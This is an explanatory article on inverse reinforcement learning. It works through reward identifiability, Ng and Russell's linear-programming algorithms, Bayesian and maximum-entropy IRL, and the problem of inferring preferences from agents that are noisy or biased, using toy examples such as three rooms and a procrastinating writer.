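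Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for rewards on states. A reward on states that produces the observed policy is unique up to a constant if every non-constant assignment of values to states leaves at least one state where two actions lead to different average values. The three rooms meet this condition. The driver's roads fall far short of it, because the driver has a choice only at the junction, and one percentage can't determine five rewards.

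If rewards can depend on actions as well, even the noisy agent leaves a gap. Cao and colleagues proved that, for a finite MDP with known dynamics and a policy that gives every action some probability, the rewards that produce the policy are exactly those of the form

$$R(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,v(s') + \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $v$ is any function of the state. It turns out to be the agent's value function. For the perfectly optimal agent of the previous section, the formula had the same first two terms, followed by $-A(s,a)$, an unknown loss for each action that the agent avoids. Here the last term is something the observer can measure. What remains unknown is $v$, and changing $v$ amounts to potential shaping averaged over the next state. In the three rooms there are nine rewards, one for each room and action. The policy supplies six independent numbers, since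 the three probabilities in each room add up to 1, and the three values of $v$ are left over.

Setting $v = 0$ gives the reward $\lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses to represent the whole family. This log-policy reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, but it explains each choice by its immediate reward alone. If someone swaps the rooms behind doors 2 and 3 and tells the agent, an agent with rewards (0, −10, 1) will switch doors. The log-policy reward depends on the door and not on the room behind it, so it predicts that 71% of the agent's moves will now be into room 2. The agent actually enters room 2 about once in 28,000 moves.

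To determine $v$, the observer needs to see behaviour under the same reward in two settings. Cao and colleagues proved that observing two noisy agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities determines that reward up to a constant, as long as the settings differ enough. In the three rooms, changing only the discount factor suffices. A patient agent gives more weight than an impatient one to where a door leads, relative to the reward for going through it, so comparing the two agents separates these motives. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a single agent is enough if its environment changes over time and it adapts.

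The gap between the discount factors matters a great deal with real data. In the three rooms, solving for $v$ involves dividing by that gap, so errors in the measured log-probabilities grow by a factor of about 2.5 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and by about 100 with 0.9 and 0.89. Rare actions are also a problem, because an observer who wants to know whether room 2 is worth −10 or −12 to the agent has to wait for the agent to go there. The section after next covers agents whose mistakes don't follow this formula.

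Since 2025, researchers have mostly extended this picture. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general state and action spaces, for tasks of fixed length. With a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the agent has zero probability of reaching. Other work adds assumptions to choose among the remaining rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) assumes that the reward is sparse or, written as a matrix, has low rank. Jenner and colleagues had already shown that each shaping family contains exactly one reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares, which gives a standard representative for comparing two rewards. Neither kind of rule adds evidence about the agent, and a sparse reward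 is a good guess only if the agent's preferences really are sparse.

### How much ambiguity can a use tolerate?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data the same, and which make no difference to each use of the reward. A kind of data is good enough for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also makes no difference to that use. They also extended the 1999 theorem, which covered only added terms that preserve the optimal policies in every task, by describing all the transformations that preserve them in a given task.

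Suppose a machine has to take over from the agent in the three rooms, with room 3 open. It will go to room 3 whether the observer picks (0, 0, 1) or (0, −10, 1). But (6, 6, 6) also fits the agent's behaviour, and a machine that maximises it may wander at random. So even for this modest purpose, optimal behaviour is not quite sufficient unless the observer requires a reward that makes the observed policy strictly best. If room 3 might close, that requirement isn't enough either, and the observer needs data from other environments or from a noisy agent.

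Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes imitating an agent from understanding it. An inferred reward that helps with imitation doesn't have to be the agent's own, but whether it is matters very much to someone who wants to know the agent's motives.

An observer also doesn't always need to identify the reward fully to make a prediction. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof shows that a reward will transfer if the transition matrices across the observed environments are linearly independent, even if the observer can't fully identify it.

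*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies the same reasoning to more than one agent. When one player moves first and another responds, recovering the second player's exact reward can take a very large amount of data, because the error bound grows with the inverse of the probability of the rarest action. The paper aims instead for a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses. Even that can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies, much as the observer of the three rooms sees only an agent walking to room 3.

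## How did Ng and Russell's algorithms choose a reward, and what did their tests show?

The 2000 theorem defines a cone of rewards that make the observed policy optimal, and this cone always includes a reward of zero everywhere. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, points out that an observer could give the theorem's inequalities to linear programming software with nothing to maximise. The software could then return the zero reward, which is useless.

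Ng and Russell therefore gave the software an objective to maximise, which favoured small rewards and rewards that put the observed policy clearly ahead of its alternatives. Both preferences are heuristics, and according to The Gradient, Ng and Russell acknowledged that others might be useful.

### A linear program for a known policy

Suppose that there are finitely many states and the observer knows the whole policy, with the actions renamed so that the agent always takes $a_1$. For any other action $a$ in state $s$, the theorem's left-hand side gives a number:

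$$G_a(s) = \left[(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\right]_s.$$

This is the amount by which the Q-value of $a_1$ exceeds the Q-value of $a$, divided by $\gamma$. The smallest such gap in a state belongs to the next-best action. Ng and Russell add up these smallest gaps over all states and subtract a penalty for the size of the rewards:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a_1} G_a(s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{s} |R(s)|$$

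$$\text{subject to} \quad G_a(s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a \neq a_1, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{\max}.$$

The constraints limit the choice to rewards that satisfy the theorem, under which the observed policy is optimal. Without the bound $R_{\max}$ and the penalty, there would be no best reward, because doubling every reward doubles the gaps in value between the observed actions and the alternatives. The observer chooses $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty on large rewards.

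A minimum and an absolute value are not linear, so the problem needs rewriting before linear programming software can solve it. The usual trick is to add two more unknowns per state, $t_s$ for the smallest gap and $u_s$ for the size of the reward:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_s \left(t_s - \lambda u_s\right)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad 0 \le t_s \le G_a(s), \qquad -u_s \le R(s) \le u_s, \qquad u_s \le R_{\max}.$$

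The software raises each $t_s$ to the smallest gap and lowers each $u_s$ to $|R(s)|$. A grid of 25 squares with four actions has 75 unknowns and 75 gaps to check, a small problem even for a computer from 2000. The review *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes that the objective is convex when it is written as a loss and the rewards depend only on states. The software therefore can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

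### What λ does in the three rooms

The agent in the three rooms always goes to room 3. In every room, the gap to "go to room 1" is $R_3 - R_1$ and the gap to "go to room 2" is $R_3 - R_2$, so the next-best action leads to whichever of those two rooms is better. With rewards between −1 and 1, the program maximises

$$3\left(R_3 - \max(R_1, R_2)\right) - \lambda\left(|R_1| + |R_2| + |R_3|\right).$$

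Raising $R_3$ from 0 to 1 widens the gap in all three rooms, for a gain of 3, and costs $\lambda$. Lowering $R_1$ alone gains nothing, because room 2 is then the next best. Lowering both $R_1$ and $R_2$ to −1 gains another 3 and costs $2\lambda$. The answer therefore changes at two values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Rewards of rooms 1, 2, 3 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | −1, −1, 1 | 6 |
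| Between 1.5 and 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Above 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

An observer who sets $\lambda$ to 1.4 would conclude that the agent dislikes rooms 1 and 2 as much as it likes room 3. With $\lambda$ at 1.6, the observer would conclude that the agent neither likes nor dislikes rooms 1 and 2. The agent's behaviour fits both conclusions equally well. The program never returns (0, 0.9, 1), one of the candidates from the previous section, because an agent with those rewards would barely prefer room 3 to room 2, with a gap of only 0.1.

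The rewards in the table jump rather than shrink as $\lambda$ grows. Doubling every reward doubles both the gaps and the penalty, and so doubles the whole objective. If a reward function scores above zero, scaling it up raises its score, until the reward in one of the states reaches $R_{\max}$. If no reward function scores above zero, the best choice is zero everywhere. The penalty therefore determines which states get a reward, and $R_{\max}$ sets the scale of the rewards.

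Ng and Russell noticed this threshold. Vaidyanath, in a blog review of the paper titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reports their advice to set $\lambda$ just below it, which gives the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere. In the three rooms that is (0, 0, 1). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the threshold. Write $J$ for minus the sum of gaps. Then

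$$\lambda^{\max} = \inf_{z \in \partial J(0)} \|z\|_\infty,$$

where each $z$ is a list of slopes, one per state, that describes how $J$ changes as the rewards move away from zero, and $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest slope in the list, ignoring signs. $J$ has a corner at zero, so there is more than one such list. In the three rooms they are $(3\theta,\ 3(1-\theta),\ -3)$ for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The largest slope is always 3, which matches the table. For larger problems, people usually search for the threshold by bisection.

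Parr's slides give a different objective, which adds up the gaps between the best action and *all* the other actions. Arora and Doshi, like Vaidyanath, describe the next-best version, which uses only the gap to the second-best action. In the three rooms, Parr's version gives the same sequence of answers, with the thresholds at 3 and 6. But if every room gets another door to room 1, the gap $R_3 - R_1$ counts twice in Parr's sum, and for $\lambda$ between 3 and 6 the answer becomes (−1, 0, 1). The agent then seems to dislike room 1 and not room 2, only because more doors lead to room 1. The next-best version's answers don't change.

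### Is a small reward a simple one?

The Gradient explains the penalty as a way to keep the reward non-zero in only a few states. That is a reasonable idea of simplicity, but zero has no special status in the theory. The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 0) differ by a constant, so they describe the same preferences in every environment. Their absolute sums are 1 and 2, however, so the penalty is twice as large for the second.

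This does no harm when the penalty only chooses between two ways of writing the same preferences. The switch at 1.5 is such a case, because adding 1 to each number in (−1, −1, 1) and halving the results gives (0, 0, 1). But the penalty also chooses between different preferences, such as (0, 0.9, 1) and (0, 0, 1), and the observer learns nothing about which is true by preferring the one with more zeros.

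Simple rewards can also be hard to learn from. If only the far corner of a grid carries a reward, a learner that starts in the opposite corner receives only zeros until it happens to reach that square. Extra rewards for getting closer, of the kind the 1999 shaping theorem permits, would probably speed up learning, but they would also raise the sum of the rewards' absolute values. Ng and Russell seem to have recognized this, because Vaidyanath lists "easy to learn" rewards among their plans for future work, and Mittal (2023), a one-page course summary, lists potential-based shaping among the paper's open questions.

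### The 5 by 5 grid

Ng and Russell first tested the program on a grid of 25 squares. The agent started in the lower-left corner and had to reach the upper-right corner, where it then stayed. It could move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moved in a random direction instead. Only one square carried a reward. The program received the optimal policy and the transition probabilities and had to find the reward.

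As Ng and Russell increased $\lambda$, the recovered reward became simpler. In a later reimplementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5 obtained a reward that "closely approximated the true reward". The repository's summary gives no measure of the error, so "closely" is a judgement by eye.

A smaller grid shows what could go wrong here. Take four squares, with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, no random moves, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Going up first is exactly as good as going right first, and this agent happens to go up. Compare the true reward with one that also puts −0.9 on the bottom-right square, which the agent never enters:

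| | Gap under the true reward | Gap with −0.9 on the bottom-right square |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.9 |
| Top left | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of gaps | 2 | 3.8 |
| Sum of absolute rewards | 1 | 1.9 |

The true reward scores $2 - \lambda$. The false one scores $3.8 - 1.9\lambda$, which is 1.9 times as much, so it scores higher for every $\lambda$ below 2. For $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, it scores highest of all possible rewards, and above 2 the program returns zeros. The true reward therefore never scores highest, except in a tie at exactly 2.

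The agent's choice of starting direction was arbitrary, but the recovered reward makes it look like an aversion to the square the agent skipped. A machine that maximised this reward would follow the agent's route perfectly, but it would also give up as much as 0.9 of reward elsewhere to avoid a square that the agent didn't mind.

The 5 by 5 grid has the same kind of tie. It is symmetric about the diagonal from start to goal, so on the four diagonal squares before the goal, up and right are equally good under the true reward. The gap in value between them is zero, and the objective always favours a reward that makes it larger. How far this distorts the result depends on $\lambda$ and on the other squares.

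### Basis functions for large state spaces

A car's position and velocity can take infinitely many values, so an observer can't give each state its own reward or write down one inequality per state. For such cases, Ng and Russell restricted the reward to a weighted sum of basis functions:

$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\, \phi_i(s).$$

The observer picks the functions $\phi_i$ in advance and the program finds the weights $\alpha_i$. A typical basis function is a Gaussian bump, which is large near one point and fades with distance from it. The value function is then a sum with the same weights:

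$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\, V_i^\pi(s),$$

where $V_i^\pi$ is the value the policy would have if $\phi_i$ were the whole reward. The observer computes each $V_i^\pi$ once. After that, everything is linear in the weights again.

There are still infinitely many inequalities, one for each state and alternative action. Ng and Russell drew a large finite sample of states, $S_0$, and used only those. They also had to allow for a poor choice of basis functions, because there may be no non-zero weights that make the policy optimal everywhere. So they let the program break an inequality and count the breach double:

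$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{s \in S_0} \min_{a \neq a_1}\ p\!\left(\mathrm{E}_{s' \sim P_{sa_1}}\!\left[V^\pi(s')\right] - \mathrm{E}_{s' \sim P_{sa}}\!\left[V^\pi(s')\right]\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\alpha_i| \le 1,$$

with $p(x) = x$ when $x$ is at least 0 and $p(x) = 2x$ when it is negative. The expectations are the average value of the next state after $a_1$ and after $a$. Since $p(x)$ is just the smaller of $x$ and $2x$, this too is a linear program.

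Breaches count double, but the program can still choose a reward that causes one. Suppose that in rooms 1 and 2 the agent can only stay or go to room 3, where it remains, and that it always goes. The only basis function is brightness, which is 0 in room 1, 4 in room 2 and 3 in room 3. With a weight of $\alpha$, the gap is $3\alpha$ in room 1 and $-\alpha$ in room 2. Setting $\alpha = 1$ scores $3 - 2 = 1$, which beats the score of 0 for $\alpha = 0$. The program therefore assigns a positive reward to brightness, and an agent with that reward would stay in room 2, which the observed agent always leaves.

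If breaches counted more than threefold, the program would return $\alpha = 0$, meaning that brightness doesn't explain the behaviour. So a large score doesn't guarantee that the observed policy is optimal under the recovered reward. An observer has to solve the forward problem to check.

### The mountain car

Ng and Russell tested this method on the mountain car, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top, without discounting. They represented the reward with 26 Gaussian basis functions that depended on the car's position but not its velocity. The recovered reward captured the structure of the true one, which is flat across the valley with a step up at the goal.

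The choice of basis functions partly determined which reward the algorithm found. The car spends much of its time gaining speed, so a reward for going fast might well explain many of its moves. Ng and Russell excluded that explanation before the program ran by leaving velocity out of the basis functions. This was safe because they knew the true reward depended only on position. Someone studying a bee has to decide whether to include wind without knowing whether bees care about it.

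Smooth bumps also can't reproduce a sharp step exactly, so even a perfect method would return a rounded version of this reward. The rounding matters little for driving the car, because any reward that is flat in the valley and higher at the top makes a quick climb the best plan.

### Learning from trajectories alone

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell kept the harder case for last. The observer has recorded trajectories instead of the full policy, and no table of transition probabilities. Vaidyanath notes what the observer does need, which is a way to find an optimal policy for any proposed reward and a way to simulate any policy from the starting state $s_0$. (If the agent can start in several places, one can add an artificial state that leads to each of them with the right probability.)

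The reward is again a weighted sum of basis functions. To estimate a policy's value, the observer runs it $m$ times and averages the discounted total of each basis function:

$$\hat V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left[\phi_i(s_0) + \gamma\,\phi_i(s_1^{(j)}) + \gamma^2 \phi_i(s_2^{(j)}) + \dots\right],$$

where $s_t^{(j)}$ is the state at step $t$ of run $j$. Multiplying these totals by the weights and adding them gives $\hat V^\pi(s_0)$ for any reward, so the observer simulates each policy only once. The algorithm then works as follows:

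1. Estimate the totals for the expert from the recorded trajectories, and for one random policy $\pi_1$ from simulation.
2. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximise $\sum_{i=1}^{k} p\left(\hat V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - \hat V^{\pi_i}(s_0)\right)$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\pi_1$ to $\pi_k$ are the rivals found so far.
3. Find a policy that is optimal for the resulting reward, add it to the rivals and return to step 2.
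4. Stop when satisfied.

The algorithm adds each new rival policy to correct a flaw in the last reward. In the three-room example with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the expert starts in room 1 and each room has one basis function, which is 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere. A policy's totals are then its discounted visits to each room, and the expert's are (1, 0, 9). If the random policy stays in room 1 forever, its totals are (10, 0, 0). The expert's lead is $9(\alpha_3 - \alpha_1)$, so the program sets $\alpha_3 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 = -1$. Neither policy visits room 2, so its weight can be anything at this stage.

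Suppose the software happens to return 1 for $\alpha_2$. Rooms 2 and 3 are then equally good, and the best policy for this reward might go to room 2, with totals of (1, 9, 0). Adding this policy to the comparison adds the term $9(\alpha_3 - \alpha_2)$, and the program lowers $\alpha_2$ to −1. The best policy for the new reward goes to room 3, as the expert does, so the search ends.

The final weights are (−1, −1, 1), regardless of how the expert values rooms 1 and 2. The algorithm stops once the reward produces the right behaviour, so no later rival can change the weights.

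### The continuous square

For this algorithm, Ng and Russell turned the grid into a continuous square with sides of length 1. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in one of the four directions, plus some random noise. The true reward was 1 in the top-right corner, where both coordinates were at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. This corner was not absorbing, so the agent had to act to stay there despite the noise. The basis functions were two-dimensional Gaussians. Ng and Russell estimated values for each policy from 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps each.

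These numbers are large enough for good estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, steps after the 30th carry only about 4% of the total weight. A basis function between 0 and 1 has a discounted total between 0 and 10, so the total's standard deviation is at most 5. The standard error of an average is therefore at most about 0.07 with 5,000 runs and 0.7 with 50.

The algorithm found reasonable rewards, according to Shaz-5's summary. Ng and Russell also scored the resulting policies by the true reward and could not detect a difference in value from the true optimal policy. The policies did choose different moves in a small part of the square. Near the diagonal, for instance, going up and going right are almost equally good, so a policy can differ from the expert's there and lose almost no value.

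### Did they recover the reward or the behaviour?

The score under the true reward shows that a machine with the recovered reward behaves as well as the expert in the environment where the observer watched the expert, but not that the recovered reward resembles the true one. In the four-square grid, for example, a false reward led to flawless behaviour.

The evidence about the reward itself is weaker. Ng and Russell had built the problems, so they could compare the recovered rewards with the true ones, and the shapes matched well. But every true reward in these tests singled out one goal region and was flat elsewhere, which is the kind of reward the heuristics favour. The tests show that the method works when the true reward has this simple form. If room 2 had been worth 0.9 and room 3 worth 1, the same program would have missed room 2's reward completely.

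Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, later wrote that most earlier algorithms of this kind recover only the expert's policy. In an ordinary MDP, more than one cost function can explain the same policy. Dvijotham and Todorov avoided this ambiguity by studying a restricted class of MDPs in which the policy uniquely determines the cost and value functions, so no heuristic is needed to choose among candidate cost functions.

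### Are the heuristics justified?

The best argument for wide gaps is that they protect against small errors in the observer's transition probabilities. That is a reason to make the *smallest* gap large, but Ng and Russell maximise the sum of the gaps. A wide gap in one state can therefore make up for a gap of almost zero in another, where a small error can reverse the agent's preference.

Komanduru and Honorio acted on this. They pointed out that no earlier method, including the 2000 linear program, came with a guarantee that the recovered reward is right for the true dynamics when the observer only has estimates. Their alternative borrows from the support vector machine, a method for separating two groups of data by a wide margin. It requires every gap to be at least 1 and then finds the smallest reward that achieves this:

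$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_s |R(s)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_a(s) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a \neq a_1.$$

In the three rooms, this gives (0, 0, 1) with no $\lambda$ to tune. For the agent that paces between two rooms, it has no solution, because no reward on states makes pacing strictly best. The 2000 program would return zeros there for any positive $\lambda$. In Komanduru and Honorio's experiments, their version did better than the 2000 program at producing rewards that are optimal under the true dynamics.

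Neither version helps much in finding out what the agent cares about. A wide gap means that the agent would lose a lot by choosing differently, but an observer who sees only perfect choices has no evidence for that. In many real choices, the options are close in value. The ponies in Hoyt and Taylor's study switched gaits at about the speed where the two gaits used the same energy. Near that speed an accurate reward has small gaps, and the 2000 objective penalizes it for them.

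Rust's choice formula gives a different way to judge gaps in value between actions. With two actions and unit shocks, a gap of 5 makes the better action 99.3% likely, and a gap of 10 makes it 99.995% likely. If the observer always sees the better action chosen, both gaps fit the record almost equally well. The 2000 objective rises as much when the gap grows from 5 to 10 as when it grows from 0 to 5, although nearly all the improvement in fit comes from the first increase.

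The penalty on the size of rewards is easier to defend. Subtracting $\lambda |R(s)|$ amounts to assuming, before seeing any behaviour, that most states have a reward of about zero and a few have a large one. This is a sensible assumption for a robot that has to reach a goal. In their 2007 paper on Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir made such prior beliefs explicit and combined them with the expert's actions to give a probability for each possible reward. They reported strong improvements over earlier "heuristic-based approaches".

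### How practical was the trajectory algorithm?

Parr, who once wrote a paper with Russell, describes the trajectory algorithm in his slides as "not very practical/efficient but still important first step". Its main drawback is that each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem to add just one rival policy. The alternative, which Parr calls "the hard way", is to compare the expert with every possible policy at once. This is infeasible even on the 5 by 5 grid, where four choices in each of 24 squares make about 280 trillion policies. Adding policies one at a time is called constraint generation, and Parr notes that it has no guarantees in general. Ng and Russell gave no bound on the number of rounds and no precise stopping rule. Abbeel and Ng provided bounds for a revised version in 2004.

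The algorithm also has a weakness in that it adds up the expert's leads over all rival policies, so a very poor rival from the first round counts as much as a close competitor found later. Suppose the expert beats rival A by 10 on one basis function and by 1 on another, and trails rival B by 3 on the first while leading by 1 on the second. With both weights at 1, the expert leads A by 11 and trails B by 2, which the algorithm doubles to 4, for a total of 7. Lowering the first weight to one third would bring the expert level with B, but the total would be only 4.3. The algorithm therefore keeps both weights at 1, which gives a reward under which B is better than the expert.

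The loop can correct this mistake, but that takes another full round of reinforcement learning, even though the problem has only two numbers. If the next round finds B again and adds it to the list a second time, the deficit counts as 8, the total for equal weights drops to 3, and the program switches to the weights that bring the expert level.

The method needs many trajectories from the expert, too. A simulated agent can produce 5,000 in moments, but a driver who commutes 250 days a year would need 20 years to make 5,000 trips home. With only a few dozen trips, the estimates of the expert's totals are rough, and the program may fit a reward to chance events. The method also could not handle an agent that doesn't see the full state, such as a driver who only hears about a jam on the radio. Ng and Russell left that case open, and Choi and Kim later developed algorithms for it in *Inverse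 Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2011).

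## What if the observed agent does not act optimally?

The driver takes the coast road on nine evenings and the motorway on the tenth, after missing the turning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell aim to extract a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". As with Zurcher's engines, both choices can be optimal only if the driver is indifferent between them, which seems implausible given how often the driver takes the coast road.

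In the three-room example, two mistakes can rule out every reward function except the trivial constant ones. Suppose the agent likes room 3 best and heads there from the other rooms, but absent-mindedly walks from room 3 into room 2. The theorem then requires $R_2 = R_3$. If the agent also walks from room 2 into room 1, all three rewards must be equal.

A consistent mistake, like the driver's false belief that there is a traffic jam, is harder to notice because many reward functions still satisfy the inequalities. The observer takes the mistake for a preference.

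Ng and Russell left agents with noisy or suboptimal choices to future work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, credit Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) with the first explicit treatment. The 2006 method adds slack variables, which measure how far the observed policy falls short of alternative policies, and looks for a reward that keeps the shortfall small. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, instead let the reward change partway through a trajectory, as when a driver wants to go fast only until the coast comes into view.

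### Giving mistakes a probability

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assume that the agent tries to maximise its reward and sometimes fails. The better an action is, the more likely the agent is to choose it:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ expresses the observer's confidence in the agent. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the agent picks each with equal probability at $\alpha = 0$. It picks the better action with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, at $\alpha = 1$, and with probability 0.99 at $\alpha = 5$. Rust used the same formula for Harold Zurcher, but with the randomness representing things only Zurcher could see rather than errors.

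The observer starts with a prior probability for each possible reward and multiplies it by the probability of each recorded choice under that reward. Suppose there are only two possible rewards, one that is 1 higher for the coast road and one that is 1 higher for the motorway. With $\alpha = 1$, each evening on the coast road multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by about 2.7, and each evening on the motorway divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, after nine evenings on the coast road and one on the motorway because of a missed turning, the odds are about 3,000 to 1.

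An observer can infer only the product of $\alpha$ and the reward from behaviour, just as Zurcher's costs could be inferred from his decisions only relative to the size of the shocks. If a driver takes the coast road nine times in ten, the rewards of the two routes could differ by 2.2 with $\alpha = 1$, or by 0.44 with $\alpha = 5$.

The denominator in the formula also depends on the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir leave it out of their proof that their sampling method converges quickly. Without it, the highest-scoring reward is the maximum in every state, because raising any reward can only raise the Q-values. The full formula gives that reward a low score, because it makes the agent choose at random.

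The result is a probability distribution over rewards. A machine can act on it by using the mean reward, because Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for that reward has the smallest expected loss. Suppose the observer assigns 60% probability to rewards of (0, 0.9, 1) for rooms 1, 2 and 3, and 40% to (0, −10, 1). The mean for room 2 is −3.46, so if room 3 closes, the machine settles in room 1, even though room 2 is probably better.

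To test the method, they generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect agents. One had stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy. The other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both agents, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than the 2000 algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward. The second agent is the more interesting test because short-sightedness produces the same error repeatedly, which the formula doesn't describe, but its horizon was only slightly too short.

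### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the 2006 margin method struggles when no reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They assigned probabilities to whole paths instead. Each path has a list of features $f$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with weights $\theta$:

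$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\text{path})}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that has the right average. Suppose three routes take 10, 12 and 20 minutes, and a driver's trips average 11 minutes. The driver might split trips evenly between the first two routes, or take the first nine times in ten and the third otherwise. The most spread-out distribution with that average gives the routes probabilities of 63%, 34% and 3%. Each extra minute lowers a route's odds by about a quarter, so the weight on minutes is about −0.3.

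To find the weights, the algorithm compares the average features of the real trips with those its current weights predict. If the simulated driver makes too many left turns, the algorithm lowers the weight on left turns. It repeats this until the averages match. The simulated driver then earns as much reward as the real one under any weights on those features, including the true ones, even if the algorithm has found different weights.

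Ziebart and colleagues also criticised the formula that Ramachandran and Amir used, because it models the choice at each junction separately. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, an agent that chooses turn by turn takes the shared road half the time. Those two routes then get a probability of 25% each, and the third gets 50%. The percentages change on the way back, where the roads branch differently, even though the agent's preferences are the same. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

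They tested the models on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start points and destinations. The maximum-entropy predictions matched the real routes for 78.8% of the distance on average, against 77.3% for the turn-by-turn model, 75.3% for the margin method and 72.4% for the assumption that drivers take the fastest route. The differences are statistically significant but modest. Modelling drivers' mistakes helped less than one might expect, perhaps because taxi drivers know their city well.

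The 2008 model relies on roads being predictable. When outcomes are uncertain, it is only an approximation, and Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it favours risky actions. Suppose one action earns a guaranteed 5 and another earns 10 or −10 with equal chances. The gamble earns 0 on average, but the formula exponentiates the rewards before averaging them. This gives the gamble a weight of about 11,000 and the safe action a weight of about 148, so the model predicts that the agent will gamble 99% of the time.

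Ziebart's later version, maximum *causal* entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices and averages over outcomes first. It predicts that the agent takes the gamble 0.7% of the time. Cao and colleagues studied this same model, in which the agent gets a bonus for varying its choices. Gleave and Toyer note that the bonus treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so the model gives even clumsy demonstrations some probability. They also report that this approach has scaled to learning from pixels and to simulated robots, whereas researchers had shown Bayesian IRL to work only in fairly simple environments.

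### When the mistakes are not random

Unlike random errors, a bias does not cancel out over many observations. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She puts it off until the last possible day and then does it.

Alice may care a great deal about the paper and still put it off. Suppose doing the work is worth $-1$ to her, finishing is worth 3 but only pays off later, and anything that doesn't happen today feels half as important. Working today is worth $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$ to her, and working tomorrow is worth $(-1 + 3)/2 = 1$, so she waits. The next morning the values are the same, and she waits again. On the last day she can no longer put it off, so she works, because 0.5 is better than nothing.

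Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer who allows for random mistakes but not for this kind of discounting. After Alice waits six days, the observer is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it on the ninth day, the observer's estimate of how much she cares jumps back to about where it started, because the observer now attributes all her behavior to random mistakes. A second observer, who considers it possible that Alice discounts in this way, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

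The observer can also be wrong about what the agent knows, as with the bees that landed on empty flowers, or can mistake a reflex for a choice. If a pilot hits back at an attacker, the blow may not reveal anything about the pilot's values, but software that classifies actions in a video has to treat it as either a reflex or a choice.

A model that predicts behavior more accurately does not necessarily identify the right motive. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would drop its accuracy below 99%. An algorithm that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong motive.

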